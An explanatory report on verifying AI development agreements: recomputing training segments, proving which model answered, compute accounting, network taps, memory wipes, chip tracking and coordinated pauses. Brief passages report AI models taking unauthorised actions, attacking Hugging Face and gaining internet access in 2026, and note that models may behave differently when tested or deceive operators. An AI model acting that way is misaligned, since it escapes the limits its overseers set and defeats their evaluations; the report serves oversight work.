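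A developer could hide the use of banned data with one false segment. It could train one model on permitted data and another on banned data, then present the start of the first run and the end of the second as a single run. Baker and colleagues call this a "glue-ing" attack. Every segment except the one at the join would pass a rerun, so a verifier who reruns only a few segments could miss it. A better defence is to test every segment in ways that need little compute, such as looking for a sudden jump in the weights or checking whether the model has memorised the data it supposedly just saw. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (2023) combines tests of this kind with reruns of a small subset of segments. To improve the odds of detection, *Protecting the integrity of the training procedure of neural networks* (2020) suggests rerunning segments more often if the weights or performance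 change unusually much.

The number of reruns needed to catch a false segment depends on the share of segments that are false, not on the length of the log. If 10% are false, 29 reruns give a 95% chance of catching at least one. If a developer divided the same run into a million segments and 1% were false, 300 reruns would catch at least one about 95% of the time, using 0.03% of the run's compute. But the developer would have to store far more checkpoints, and a checkpoint for a model with a trillion weights could take 10 terabytes.

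Nguyen and colleagues reduced storage to between a fifth and a seventeenth by choosing segments after each pass through the training data and letting the trainer delete the rest. They acknowledge that if a fixed number of choices is revealed gradually, a trainer who has seen most of them knows that few checks are left.

A complete rerun of training would not catch every fraud. Baker and colleagues describe training code that copies finished weights hidden in the data instead of learning. Rerunning this code would give the same result every time, so the verifier also has to inspect it. A verifier can also set the order of the training data at random, which defeats attacks that depend on a specially arranged order. But random ordering doesn't work for reinforcement learning in which the model generates new training data as it goes, and developers now rely heavily on this kind of training.

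Recomputation also exposes the weights and data to whatever machine does the rerun. Baker and colleagues propose trusted clusters, small groups of computers that both sides physically secure. Such a cluster might not be very small. If a run used 20,000 chips to perform 10^26 operations, recomputing 3% of it would occupy about 600 similar chips for as long as the original run took.

The published tests are far from that scale. Nguyen and colleagues used models with between 100,000 and 500,000 weights. Checking the chosen segments took less than 1.5 seconds per submission, but the whole procedure took 1.5 to 2.3 times as much computation as training the model again, mostly because the verifier also trained a reference model. The verifier used this reference model to test the training records statistically. The test caught some kinds of tampering, but only rerunning the segments caught invented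 runs that replayed genuine statistics.

A frontier verifier could reasonably use reruns without the reference model, but it would still need to know how much difference to expect between two honest runs. *SciCheck* wrongly rejected up to 4.4% of honest runs. In the two-company game, a false-alarm rate of 5% per quarter ended nearly half of all agreements within three years.

### Why honest reruns differ

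Computer chips round numbers, so the order in which they add them affects the result. Suppose a chip keeps four digits. If it adds 0.4 to 1,000, it rounds the answer to 1,000, and adding another 0.4 changes nothing. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and adding 1,000 gives 1,001 after rounding. AI chips split each sum into many parts, and the order depends on the type of chip, the software and how many other requests the chip is handling.

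These tiny differences can change which of two almost equally likely words a model picks, and everything after that word may then change. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter et al., 2025) cites an experiment in which the same model received the same input 1,000 times, with no deliberate randomness, and gave 80 different outputs. In training, small differences build up from step to step, which is one reason verifiers compare short segments instead of repeating the whole run and comparing the final weights.

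The verifier therefore has to accept results that are close enough, and a cheat can exploit that. Suppose it allows an error of 1% of the distance that a segment moves the weights. Honest errors point in random directions and mostly cancel out, so over 10,000 segments they add up to about one segment's worth of movement (1% × √10,000). A cheat who always pushes the weights in the same direction could move them by up to 100 segments' worth (1% × 10,000), although later training would undo some of that. The verifier wouldn't catch this even by rerunning every segment, because each one would be within the allowed error.

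A verifier could look for errors that are consistently in the same direction, and could also reduce the noise. *DiFR* describes software that always adds numbers in the same order and can make a model's outputs identical across runs, as long as the chip and the rest of the set-up stay the same. Baker and colleagues think developers can control this randomness with little overhead when running a model. There is less evidence for training, though in some experiments the noise was small compared with the signs of cheating.

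### Tracing an answer to a model

A company could promise that its customers are using an approved model but secretly send some of their requests to a different one. An evaluator who tests a model over the internet could be deceived in the same way, because someone else chooses which model answers.

Karvonen and colleagues' main method, Token-DiFR, relies on how models choose words. A model gives every possible next token a score, and the software adds a random amount to each score and picks the token with the highest total. If the provider and the verifier start from the same seed, a number that determines all the random amounts, they should nearly always pick the same tokens. The verifier feeds the question and the finished answer into its own copy of the model, adds the same random amounts and compares its choices with the provider's. More than 98% of tokens match exactly. For the others,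 the verifier measures how much higher its own choice's total was than that of the provider's choice. A small gap is probably due to rounding, while a series of large gaps suggests a different model or altered settings.

The provider does no extra computing, and the verifier can process a finished answer faster than the provider wrote it. In tests on three models with up to 30 billion weights, 300 tokens were enough to detect almost perfectly that a provider had stored the weights in a less precise form. Detecting subtler changes took between 1,000 and 5,000 tokens. When Karvonen and colleagues mixed types of chip, the method struggled to distinguish the smallest changes to the largest model from noise, but it worked well when the provider and verifier used the same set-up.

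Another version, Activation-DiFR, compares compressed samples of the model's internal calculations and can detect the less precise weights from only two tokens. But it can't show that the model wrote the answer, because a provider could write any text, run it through the approved model and send the verifier genuine samples from that run.

Both versions require the verifier to have the model's weights. Anyone can get these for an open-weight model, and Karvonen and colleagues used Token-DiFR to check outside companies that run one of Meta's Llama models. A developer with secret weights would have to give them to an evaluator or run the check in a trusted cluster. The tolerance for rounding could also let a provider hide a message in its choices between nearly tied tokens.

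Zero-knowledge proofs remove the need to share weights, but until recently they were far too slow. On 2 November 2026, Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) introduced FlashProve, a prototype it built with outside researchers. The provider first publishes a cryptographic commitment to its weights, which works like a hash. The commitment takes about 39 minutes to make and covers roughly 16 million requests, according to Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*. After the model answers a request as usual, a chip produces a proof that the answer came from the committed weights. The customer can check the proof on an ordinary processor in about 17 seconds and learns nothing else about the weights.

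Anthropic tested FlashProve on Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, which has 400 billion weights but uses only about 17 billion for each token. One H100 chip proved about 110 tokens per second. *Anthropic’s FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the one previous proof for this model took 14.3 hours to cover 1,000 tokens. At full speed, FlashProve covers the same number in about nine seconds. *DeepProve* (Gailly, Hishon-Rezaizadeh and colleagues, 2026) reports 174 tokens per minute for GPT-2, a much smaller model from 2019.

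Even so, a proof takes 70 to 95 times as much chip time as the answer itself. A provider could reduce the total by proving only a sample of answers. If each proof takes 80 times as much chip time as an answer, proving one in every 1,000 would add about 8%. If 1% of answers came from the wrong model, 300 proofs would again give about a 95% chance of catching at least one. A single H100 could produce them in about 47 minutes, assuming 1,024 tokens per request. The verifier has to choose the sample after the provider has answered, and treat a missing proof as a failure. Otherwise the provider could use the approved model only for the requests it expects to prove.

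FlashProve could also show that the model in use is the one that was tested, without relying on secure chips. The evaluator would ask for proofs of the answers it receives during testing, and customers would later ask for proofs of their own answers against the same commitment.

Razzaq (2026) reports in *Anthropic Releases FlashProve* that each FlashProve request can contain at most 1,024 tokens, roughly two pages of English text. That rules out long documents and most work by AI agents. The software may also contain errors. Anthropic's team wrote machine-checked proofs of the main security guarantees, but Pogorelec notes that the team doesn't promise that the technical paper, the formally checked protocol and the running code all match.

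Other researchers accept weaker guarantees in return for speed. Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues (2026) replace the full proof with checks on a random sample of the calculation. This may be enough to catch a provider that regularly swaps models, but it offers less protection to someone who needs to be sure about one important answer.

### What a valid proof leaves open

None of these methods can prove that a model is safe. If an evaluator's tests miss a dangerous ability, matching hashes only confirm that the company is using the model that was tested. A model with the same weights may also behave differently when it detects that someone is testing it. Scher and Thiergart point out that evaluation science may be too immature to verify many important properties of a model, even with perfect security.

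Similarly, a proof about training can show that a developer used the declared data, but nobody can yet reliably predict from reading a dataset whether the resulting model will deceive its operators. A proof that an answer came from a particular model doesn't show whether the answer is true or what the company did with it.

A commitment may also fail to reduce the danger even if the developer keeps it. Baker and colleagues note that even if a verifier can confirm that a training run stayed below a certain number of operations, someone still has to work out whether that limit addresses the danger.

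All these methods start from something the developer has declared, so they would miss a model trained on hidden chips. Recomputation can still help find hidden work. According to *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026), a verifier that measures electricity use can put a much tighter limit on how much compute could be hidden if it can also rerun the declared work.

### What developers can use now

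| Method | Largest test | Extra computing | Main obstacle at the frontier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attestation | Already in commercial use | Very little for the signature itself | The developer owns the chips and could tamper with them |
| Token-DiFR | 30 billion weights | None for the provider; the verifier reprocesses a sample of answers | The verifier needs the weights |
| FlashProve | 400 billion weights | 70 to 95 times the chip time of each answer it proves | Short requests only |
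| *SciCheck* | 500,000 weights | 1.5 to 2.3 times the cost of training | No test on a large model |

An evaluator that already has access to a developer's weights, or can run checks on the developer's own computers, could start using Token-DiFR soon. Attestation is ready for agreements whose members mainly worry about mistakes or a few dishonest employees. It is much weaker against a company willing to attack its own chips. FlashProve works, but Сизов (2026) reports in *Anthropic працює над системою для підтвердження ідентичності моделей штучного інтелекту* that neither Anthropic nor any other developer plans to deploy it.

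Checking a whole frontier training run is still hypothetical. A full zero-knowledge proof would require an extremely large amount of computation. If proving the training took 70 times as much computation as the training itself, the proof for a 145-day run would take the same chips about 28 years. Random reruns require much less computation, but they depend on trusted clusters and on better defences against false logs. Baker and colleagues expect that cheaters will be able to evade most of the technical methods until research makes substantial progress.

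Developers can prepare now by saving checkpoints and publishing their hashes. A hash proves that a checkpoint existed on a certain date only if the developer had published the hash by then. A company that wants to prove in 2028 how it trained a model in 2027 therefore has to start keeping these records before that training begins.

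## Checking that no computing power is hidden

A developer could publish every checkpoint hash for one model, pass every rerun, and still train a second model in secret. Undeclared compute is any chips or computations that a developer hides from the verifier. Baker and colleagues point out that a developer can run secret work either on chips the verifier knows about or on chips the verifier doesn't know about. Detecting each requires different evidence, and a cheating developer will choose whichever the verifier watches less closely.

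### The size of the signal

A very large training run is hard to hide because it uses so much electricity. The earlier example run of 10^26 operations used 20,000 chips for 145 days, so finishing it in 100 days would take about 29,000 chips. Both figures assume that each chip does 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second, which is 40% of its maximum of 10^15. If each chip draws 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of cooling and networking, the 100-day run needs about 40 megawatts, roughly the average demand of 30,000 American homes.

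| Size of hidden run | Chips needed for 100 days | Power | Share of a million-chip fleet |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^26 operations | 29,000 | 40 megawatts | 2.9% |
| 10^25 operations | 2,900 | 4 megawatts | 0.29% |
| 10^24 operations | 290 | 0.4 megawatts | 0.03% |

The smallest run in the table would fit in a few server racks. A developer can also shrink the signal by spreading a run over several sites or a longer time, and better training methods shrink it every year. The last column shows that, for a company with a million chips, a run of 10^26 operations is such a small share of the total that a 3% measurement error could hide it.

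### Accounting for every chip-day

In compute accounting, the verifier compares the work that known chips could have done with the work the developer declares. For example, the verifier might check 100 days of work at a data centre with 50,000 known chips.

| Item | Chip-days |
|---|---|
| Available: 50,000 chips for 100 days | 5,000,000 |
| Declared training run of 10^26 operations | 2,900,000 |
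| Answering customers' requests | 1,500,000 |
| Repairs and idle time | 400,000 |
| Unexplained | 200,000 |

The unexplained chip-days would be enough for a hidden run of about 7 × 10^24 operations. If the verifier's estimate of the total could also be wrong by 5%, another 250,000 chip-days might be missing, and the hidden run could be as large as 1.6 × 10^25 operations. Ten sites with the same gap could together hide more than 10^26 operations, although no single site would look very suspicious.

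The verifier can estimate the total computing power in use from power meters and other sensors. Baker and colleagues list three signs of hidden work: declared jobs seem to run unnecessarily slowly, chips use more power than those jobs need, or sensor readings from the chips don't match the kind of work declared. Power records show when a company is training and roughly on what scale, but reveal almost nothing about the model itself.

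A cheating developer can respond by overstating the chip time its declared work took. In the example, the developer says that its chips ran at 40% of their maximum during the declared run. If they actually ran at 50%, the run took only 2.3 million chip-days, and the other 580,000 were available for a secret run a quarter as large as the declared one. The verifier therefore needs an independent estimate of how efficiently each job should run, which it can get by recomputing part of the job. A developer whose declared training is much less efficient than its rivals' should have to explain why.

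### Copying and limiting network traffic

Power meters can't distinguish a permitted job from a forbidden one that uses the same amount of energy. Network taps, which copy the data moving through a cable, give the verifier more to work with. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, propose placing taps on every information-carrying cable between a group of chips and the outside world. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips*, a working design from June 2026, describes how such a system could check the traffic without showing it to the verifier:

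1. A passive splitter, an optical part with no computing logic, sends a copy of the signal to the tap.
2. The tap hashes the traffic and sends the verifier only the hashes. The developer keeps the traffic itself.
3. The verifier later picks some hashes at random, and the developer enters the matching traffic into a secure computer system inside its own facility.
4. This system checks whether the declared work would have produced that traffic, and reports the result in a format that both sides agreed in advance.

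Each side can use its own devices and cross-check the results, so the two sides don't have to trust the same processor and need to inspect only the simple optical parts together. The design avoids chips that both sides must trust because arms control researchers spent three decades trying to build trusted electronics for nuclear treaties and succeeded only with extremely simple ones.

A verifier needs to catch a cheating developer only once. But a mismatch could also come from faulty software or a random hardware error, so the two sides have to agree on how to investigate a mismatch before one occurs.

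The taps handle customers' conversations and trade secrets, which could leak if someone compromised the secure system. Baker and colleagues note that taps are useful only if the traffic is unencrypted or the developer shares the key. Taps between individual chips would reveal more than taps at the edge of a cluster, but the strongest versions require manufacturers to redesign the hardware around the chips.

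A cheat could try to bypass the taps with an extra cable or a side channel (an unintended route such as radio emissions). *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, combines enclosures, sensors, jamming and surprise inspections to limit such leaks to a few kilobits per second. It estimates, based on a three-week study, that the parts would cost less than 1% as much as the cluster. At 5 kilobits per second, sending out a one-terabyte model would take about 50 years, but sending a 10-kilobyte description of a new training method would take 16 seconds.

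A verifier could instead limit the speed of traffic between groups of chips, without reading it. During training, chips repeatedly exchange gradients (the corrections to a model's weights), whereas answering questions mostly involves sending text. Scher and Thiergart give the example of groups of 128 chips with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones to the outside. Sending a terabyte of gradients takes 2.5 seconds at 400 gigabytes per second, but about 116 days at 100 kilobytes per second.

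These limits reveal nothing about the model or its users, but they would interfere with services such as video generation. They are weaker against training methods that need less communication, particularly reinforcement learning, much of which consists of a model attempting tasks and so looks like ordinary use. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* concludes that current prototypes would probably not slow training much. It argues that stricter measures, such as accounting for more than 95% of the computation or wiping the chips' memory every few minutes, could gain at least a year. That gain could disappear if AI systems were already inventing better training methods quickly.

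### Proving that a server has erased its memory

Secret training also needs somewhere to store its progress. If a developer has to erase a server completely and reload only approved models, any secret work left on it is lost. Deleting files doesn't prove that the server has been erased, because the verifier can't tell whether copies remain.

*Memory Wipes*, by the hardware engineering firm Amodo Design, reports a test of a way to prove that a server has erased its memory, which is to fill the memory with new data. The verifier sends the server a starting number, which the server uses to calculate a huge set of other numbers, each depending on earlier ones. The server writes these over whatever its memory contained. The verifier then asks for numbers from random locations and allows about a thousandth of a second for each answer. In that time, the processor Amodo tested could perform about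 41,000 steps of the calculation, but recreating a missing number would take at least 65,536. If the server answers in time, it must have stored the numbers, which leaves almost no room for anything else.

Based on tests with Nvidia H200 chips, Amodo estimates that wiping one tray of the newer GB200 system, excluding its disks, would take about 43 minutes. Wiping the disks as well could take more than 24 hours. One test disk was specified to write 4,000 megabytes per second but averaged about 160 when Amodo filled it. Amodo also corrected its first published results, which had left out part of the security requirement.

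The verifier sees only meaningless numbers, so a wipe exposes very little, but it interrupts the developer's work. A wipe takes 43 minutes, so it couldn't be done every few minutes, and doing it every six hours would take up about 12% of the server's time. With incoming traffic limited to 100 kilobytes per second, a developer could load about 2 gigabytes of unapproved weights between six-hourly wipes, a tiny part of a terabyte-sized model. A cheating developer could also move data to another device during the wipe. The verifier therefore has to test all connected memory at the same time, including the memory in network switches, which Amodo hasn't yet worked out how to wipe.

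### Finding undeclared chips

Taps and power meters can't detect work in a building the verifier doesn't know about. Scher and Thiergart recommend tracking chips instead of relying on finding secret data centres, because developers can spread training over many sites but buy their chips through a narrow supply chain. A register could list each chip's owner and location from manufacture to destruction. Inspectors could start counting chips and installing cameras immediately.

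Checking a random sample of the register is enough, as it is with reruns of training. If 3% of the registered chips were missing, checking 100 entries would find at least one missing chip 95% of the time. The check can't detect chips that never entered the register, such as smuggled chips or those sold before the register began. Someone could also hide working chips by reporting them as broken, so an unusually high failure rate is a reason to inspect.

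New chips could report their own locations. A chip would sign replies to messages from servers in known places, and the delay would show roughly how far the chip was from each server. The verifier would learn little else, but someone who extracted the chip's secret key could fake its location.

Large projects also leave records with builders, power companies and suppliers. TechPowerUp's *News Posts matching #H200* reports that Bloomberg used investment approvals and tender documents to trace plans for 36 data centres in China's western deserts, with more than 115,000 Nvidia chips. A developer trying to hide computing power would leave fewer public records. For an agreement between companies, the most useful documents may be chip makers' sales records and cloud providers' bills, which reveal a customer's spending and growth but not its models.

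Satellite images can show new buildings, and infrared images can show the heat those buildings give off, without exposing anything about the models inside. Both are much better for detecting one 40-megawatt site than ten 4-megawatt sites or chips inside an ordinary-looking factory. Baker and colleagues treat satellite images as a supplement because a determined developer could build underground or underwater. But that would involve specialised contractors, one of whom might reveal the project.

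*AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* describes a US-China agreement proposed in AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*. It estimates that about 99% of AI compute is in large data centres that countries could declare. Even if that is right, the remaining 1% could matter. If the world had 10 million chips of the kind in the first example, 1% would be 100,000, enough for three runs of 10^26 operations in 100 days. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* notes that past intelligence estimates of hidden assets such as tanks and warheads had a median error of about 15%, but expects chips to be easier to count.

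### People who know about a violation

Training frontier AI models has usually involved many people. Baker and colleagues counted 287 named contributors to OpenAI's GPT-4 and 1,254 to Google's Gemini. If 100 people know about a secret project and each has an independent 1% chance of reporting it, the chance that at least one does is 63%. With ten people, it falls to 10%.

A good whistleblower programme would confidentially show employees what their company had declared, since they couldn't otherwise recognise a false declaration. It would also give them regular meetings with the verifier, protection from retaliation and perhaps financial rewards. Verifiers could also interview staff and look for contradictions. Both methods could expose trade secrets, so the parties would limit the questions to compliance.

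A company can defeat these methods by using a small, loyal team. This will become easier as AI does more of the engineering, though someone still has to install the chips and maintain the building. National intelligence agencies can look for violations without a company's cooperation, but they may collect far more than an agreement needs and often can't share their evidence. Companies can't legally spy on each other in the same way, so a private agreement has to rely more on staff, suppliers and auditors.

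### The six layers of verification

Baker and colleagues group the main methods into six layers. In principle, each layer could verify an entire agreement, so if one failed, the others could back it up.

| Layer | Secret work on known chips | Undeclared chips | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security features inside AI chips | Chips sign records of their work | Chips refuse to run forbidden work | Researchers have repeatedly broken such features |
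| Network taps | Traffic doesn't match declared work | Chip tracking or locked servers | The strongest taps need redesigned hardware |
| Power and other physical sensors | Chips use more time or power than declared work needs | Chip tracking or locked servers | Large margins of error |
| Whistleblower programmes | Engineers report it | Builders or suppliers report them | A small team may stay silent |
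| Interviews | Answers contradict the declaration | Answers contradict the declaration | Staff may lie convincingly |
| National intelligence | Human sources or intercepted messages | Human sources or intercepted messages | Others can't easily check the evidence |

The layers also support each other. For example, tampering with a network tap requires people who might report it. If three layers each had an independent 20% chance of catching a breach in a given quarter, together they would have a 49% chance of catching it. In the earlier two-company game, that detection rate would deter cheating at d = 0.9 but not at d = 0.6.

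The layers are less independent than they appear in the table. Taps and sensors both need another method to find undeclared chips. Baker and colleagues suggest that one layer could use chip tracking and the other tamper-proof servers that lock themselves when they aren't complying. Those servers still face serious technical problems, so for now both layers would depend on the same chip records and could fail together.

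The first layer may eventually be the most precise, but it is also the hardest to add to existing equipment. Replacing 4 million insecure chips at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion, by Baker and colleagues' figures.

### Pilots on real hardware

Amodo Design is testing network taps and DiFR, which compares a model's outputs with recomputed ones, on a rack of H200 chips. It is also working on power analysis and memory wipes, according to its paper *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*. Amodo's memory-wipe measurements are the most detailed results that either it or Lucid Computing, a start-up running another pilot, has published about this work. They show that one component works in a small test, but they don't measure how often the complete system would catch cheating.

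Lucid Computing's *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe* describes a test on two servers, each with eight H100 chips, at a government-funded research institute. The servers will continue to run real jobs. Lucid will try to verify where the chips are, what they are doing and which model they have loaded. The institute runs a red team that attacks the system, for example by faking power readings or tampering with the equipment. Lucid doesn't see the test plan in advance, and the two sides agree before testing how to publish the results, including failures.

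Lucid aims to estimate computation from power use with an error of no more than 10%. Its announcement gives targets rather than results, and Lucid acknowledges that 16 chips are far from a frontier cluster and that nobody has solved the problem of scaling up to 100,000. Lucid has a separate test site, a single cabinet, for power, network and physical monitoring. Its *AI Infra Field Guide* warns that this site isn't suitable for measuring the signals of large AI jobs.

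Both companies are describing their own work and would benefit from more interest in verification. Lucid's independent red team would provide better evidence than a builder's demonstration, but such evidence is scarce. Lucid reports that Amodo's review of the field rated physical security, tap installation and the security of recomputation servers as "not on track", and found that attack tests on recomputation had not begun.

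### How long a usable system would take

| Step | Estimated time | Source of the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Count chips and install cameras | Could start immediately | Scher and Thiergart |
| Start whistleblower programmes and interviews | Relatively little preparation | Baker and colleagues |
| Disconnect fast links between racks and limit traffic | Within a year | *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* |
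| Complete an independently attacked test on 16 chips | 18 months | Lucid Computing |
| Design and test a secure processor to add to existing chips | Less than two years for one version | Scher and Thiergart |

*There is no need for mutually trusted chips* sets a design requirement that the system can be installed in existing data centres within weeks or months, using parts that suppliers already make. That period excludes the time needed to develop and test the system. Scher and Thiergart wrote in 2024 that most of the methods in their catalogue needed years of research before they could be used. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* gives a more optimistic assessment of some methods. It describes recomputation and accounting for memory as likely to be workable at short notice, but memory wipes as unlikely to be practical.

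No one who made these estimates has run a complete system on a frontier cluster. A basic system of chip counts, supplier records, power meters and staff reports could probably start within months. A technical system that can withstand a developer determined to cheat seems at least two years away, since Lucid's 18-month project covers only 16 chips and the example run needs about 1,800 times as many.

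An agreement that starts sooner has to set limits that its verifier can check. If a company has a million chips and the verifier's estimate could be wrong by 10%, up to 100,000 chips could be doing undeclared work. They could complete about 3.5 × 10^26 operations in 100 days, so the verifier couldn't enforce a limit of 10^26 operations from power readings alone. It would have a much better chance of enforcing a limit of 10^27, because exceeding that in 100 days would take about 290,000 chips.

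## Agreeing to slow down or pause together

If a verifier can detect a training run of 10^27 operations, developers can agree not to start one until they have finished certain safety work. In a coordinated pause, several developers stop specified work under the same conditions. This is the most demanding arrangement for developers, because a company may have to stop profitable work over a danger that has appeared only in a rival's model.

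### A pause in five steps

Alaga and Schuett, of the Centre for the Governance of AI, proposed a scheme with five steps in *Coordinated pausing* (2023):

1. Developers or outside auditors test frontier models for dangerous capabilities.
2. If a model fails a set of tests, its developer stops training it.
3. The other developers learn of the result and pause work on similar models.
4. The developer isolates the model, works out why it failed and adds safeguards.
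5. Developers resume work only when they reach agreed safety thresholds.

Besides pausing training, developers would stop releasing the failed model and similar ones, restrict access to similar models that customers already use, and hold back related research papers. This means participants couldn't release their frontier models for download.

This pause starts only after a failed test, unlike a general moratorium, which would stop development regardless of test results. Alaga and Schuett want a high threshold because pausing is so disruptive, but they don't propose a number or define a "similar" model.

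For example, companies A, B and C might agree that each will pause if its own model, or a similar one, escapes from a closed test environment in more than 1% of attempts. They count two models as similar if their scores on a common capability index are within 10 points of each other. A's new model scores 180 and escapes in 4 of 100 attempts, so A pauses. B also pauses because its model scores 174. C's model scores 160, so C can continue until it reaches 170. If C gains 2.5 points a month, it has to pause after four months.

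Alaga and Schuett suggest a stricter standard for resuming than for pausing. A might have to complete 300 attempts, on a wider range of tests, without a single escape. If the true escape rate were still 1%, A would pass only about 5% of the time. B will probably want to resume before A has repaired its model, so the agreement should specify whether B may resume once its own model passes.

### Who can start and end a pause

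Alaga and Schuett describe four versions of the scheme. A failed set of tests triggers all four, but the versions differ in who runs the tests and who decides what happens next.

| Version | Who tests | Who tells the other developers | Who enforces the pause | Who ends it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public pressure | Developers, outsiders or both | Developers publish their results | Nobody, apart from critics and whistleblowers | Each developer for itself |
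| Contract between developers | An auditor | The developer whose model failed | The other developers, through penalties in the contract | The developers together |
| Shared auditor | The auditor | The auditor | The auditor | The auditor |
| Law | An auditor | A regulator | The regulator, with fines | The regulator, on the auditor's advice |

A pause that relies on public pressure is the easiest version to start but also the weakest. Each company can choose tests that its model will pass, and a single company that doesn't pause may be enough to cause severe harm.

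A contract adds penalties, but in many countries it is hard to force a company to keep its promise rather than pay for breaking it. If secret work during a pause were worth $2 billion to a company, and the company had a 30% chance of getting caught, the penalty would have to be at least $6.7 billion to deter the work. Alaga and Schuett suggest tying penalties to revenue. They also suggest that the Frontier Model Forum could make pausing a condition of membership.

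They consider a shared auditor the best balance between what would help society and what companies might accept. The auditor would apply the same tests to everyone and could pass on a warning without the developers talking to each other. But companies would be giving one body the power to halt work worth billions of dollars.

Developers could let any one of several auditors trigger a pause, but that would make false alarms more likely. Requiring a second, independent set of tests to confirm each failure would reduce false alarms, including deliberate ones. A company that has fallen behind might want a pause to catch up, and a leader might want one to hold its rivals back.

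A law could bind companies that refuse to sign an agreement, and it would involve a government that answers to voters. Alaga and Schuett think developers should eventually have a legal duty to pause. But they warn that legislation is slow, companies may lobby to weaken it, and a regulator may be reluctant to use its powers.

No group of developers has tried the full scheme. Alaga and Schuett cite a survey of 51 experts, 93% of whom agreed that developers should pause if they detect sufficiently dangerous capabilities. This is good support for a pause by the company that finds the danger, but the survey statement didn't mention that company's rivals.

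A pause can fail even if everyone obeys it, because researchers can keep improving their methods on small models and apply all those improvements at once when large training runs resume. Some safety techniques, such as training on human feedback, also make models more capable. A verifier could check for this by comparing the first model trained after the pause with the trend in capabilities before it. If that model catches up with the trend soon after a three-month pause ends, the pause gained little time.

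### Anthropic's conditions and Amodei's alternative

In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its promise of a unilateral halt. Kaplan said at the time that stopping training while competitors continued "wouldn't actually help anyone" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic warns AI could soon build itself without human involvement*). In June, the company published its conditions for a joint pause in *When AI builds itself*.

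Several well-resourced developers at or near the frontier, in more than one country, would have to agree to stop under the same conditions. They would need rules on what starts a pause, what ends it and who oversees it, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic urges a coordinated, verifiable pause for frontier AI*. They would also need systems to confirm that the others had stopped and that nobody was secretly using the pause to get ahead. In a passage Slashdot quoted, Anthropic wrote that if such systems existed, "we expect that we would slow down or temporarily pause", provided the other leading developers verifiably did the same.

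These conditions leave most of the agreement's terms unspecified. A commentary from the National University of Singapore objects that Anthropic named no criteria for ending a pause. Without such criteria, a company can't know how long a pause it is agreeing to.

In September, Amodei proposed a less drastic approach, which he called pacing. He wrote that it "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". Companies would keep training models but take enough time to make them safe, and outside evaluators would confirm that they did. The plan starts with embedded evaluators at every frontier developer. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress, and their governments would seek an agreement with authoritarian states.

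In his November essay, Amodei turned part of this into proposals for US law. Developers would have to assess the risks each time they started training a new frontier model or using it internally, and the government could block models that posed an unacceptable risk. He also proposed a waiting period, initially of 60 to 90 days, before a developer could use a significantly more capable model to help build later ones.

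The same essay calls pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". Amodei argues that authoritarian states must not build AI first, that the technology has great benefits and that developers can build it safely. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. This is compatible with the company's June statement if Anthropic wants a pause only as an emergency option. But a rival negotiating with Anthropic would need to know what counts as an emergency, and neither essay names a test result that would make the company stop.

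### The pauses of 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic have both slowed some of their work without a joint agreement.

| Company | When | What it stopped or delayed | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Two weeks in August | Some reinforcement learning | Its models had attacked Hugging Face |
| Anthropic | Several weeks, after incidents reported in July | Riskier reinforcement learning on unreleased models | Its models had taken unauthorised actions in cybersecurity tests |
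| OpenAI | 20 September to 1 October | Training and evaluation of its most capable models | A research model had gained limited internet access |
| Anthropic | November until at least January | Pretraining of its next generation of models | It wanted more time for security and alignment |

The summer pauses gave the companies time to fix problems. Anthropic used its pause to introduce real-time monitoring and strengthen its test environments, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026). By 1 September it had resumed most of the work, but some high-risk training tasks were still on hold pending manual review or better monitoring. OpenAI described its second pause in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026).

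These pauses were uncoordinated. No rival had to stop, and each company decided for itself when to resume. Anthropic disclosed its summer pause only in September, so rivals couldn't have matched it at the time. In *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026), Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, welcomed the summer pauses but said the industry needs "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier".

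Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and each team had to meet set security criteria before returning to its old job. This requirement would be worth copying in a joint agreement, which could end a pause when developers meet a list of conditions rather than on a fixed date.

Anthropic announced on 30 November that it would extend its pretraining delay if it wasn't satisfied with its progress by January, and that it had paused the general release of new frontier models until its misuse filters improve, according to Constantin (2026) in *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*. More than 100 technical staff, including several senior leaders of capabilities research, are moving to safety and security work.

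Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using it for research to improve future models. BNN Bloomberg's *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026) notes that this is shorter than the 60 to 90 days Amodei recommends for everyone. Amodei calls the wait an experiment and may lengthen it.

The wait would be harder for outsiders to check than the pretraining delay. A large training run shows up in power and chip records, but a verifier can confirm the wait only by finding out which model each researcher and AI agent used. Embedded evaluators could check this in the company's usage logs.

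### How much time a delay buys

The AI Futures Project, a non-profit that forecasts AI progress, estimated that Anthropic's six-week delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) adds that the group's model probably underestimates this effect slightly.

The model simulates how AI speeds up the research that produces better AI. The estimate is so small largely because Anthropic is delaying one training run while its research continues. If training efficiency grows sixfold a year, six weeks of research has the same effect as giving the run 23% more compute. The January run should therefore produce a better model than a November run would have, which recovers some of the lost time.

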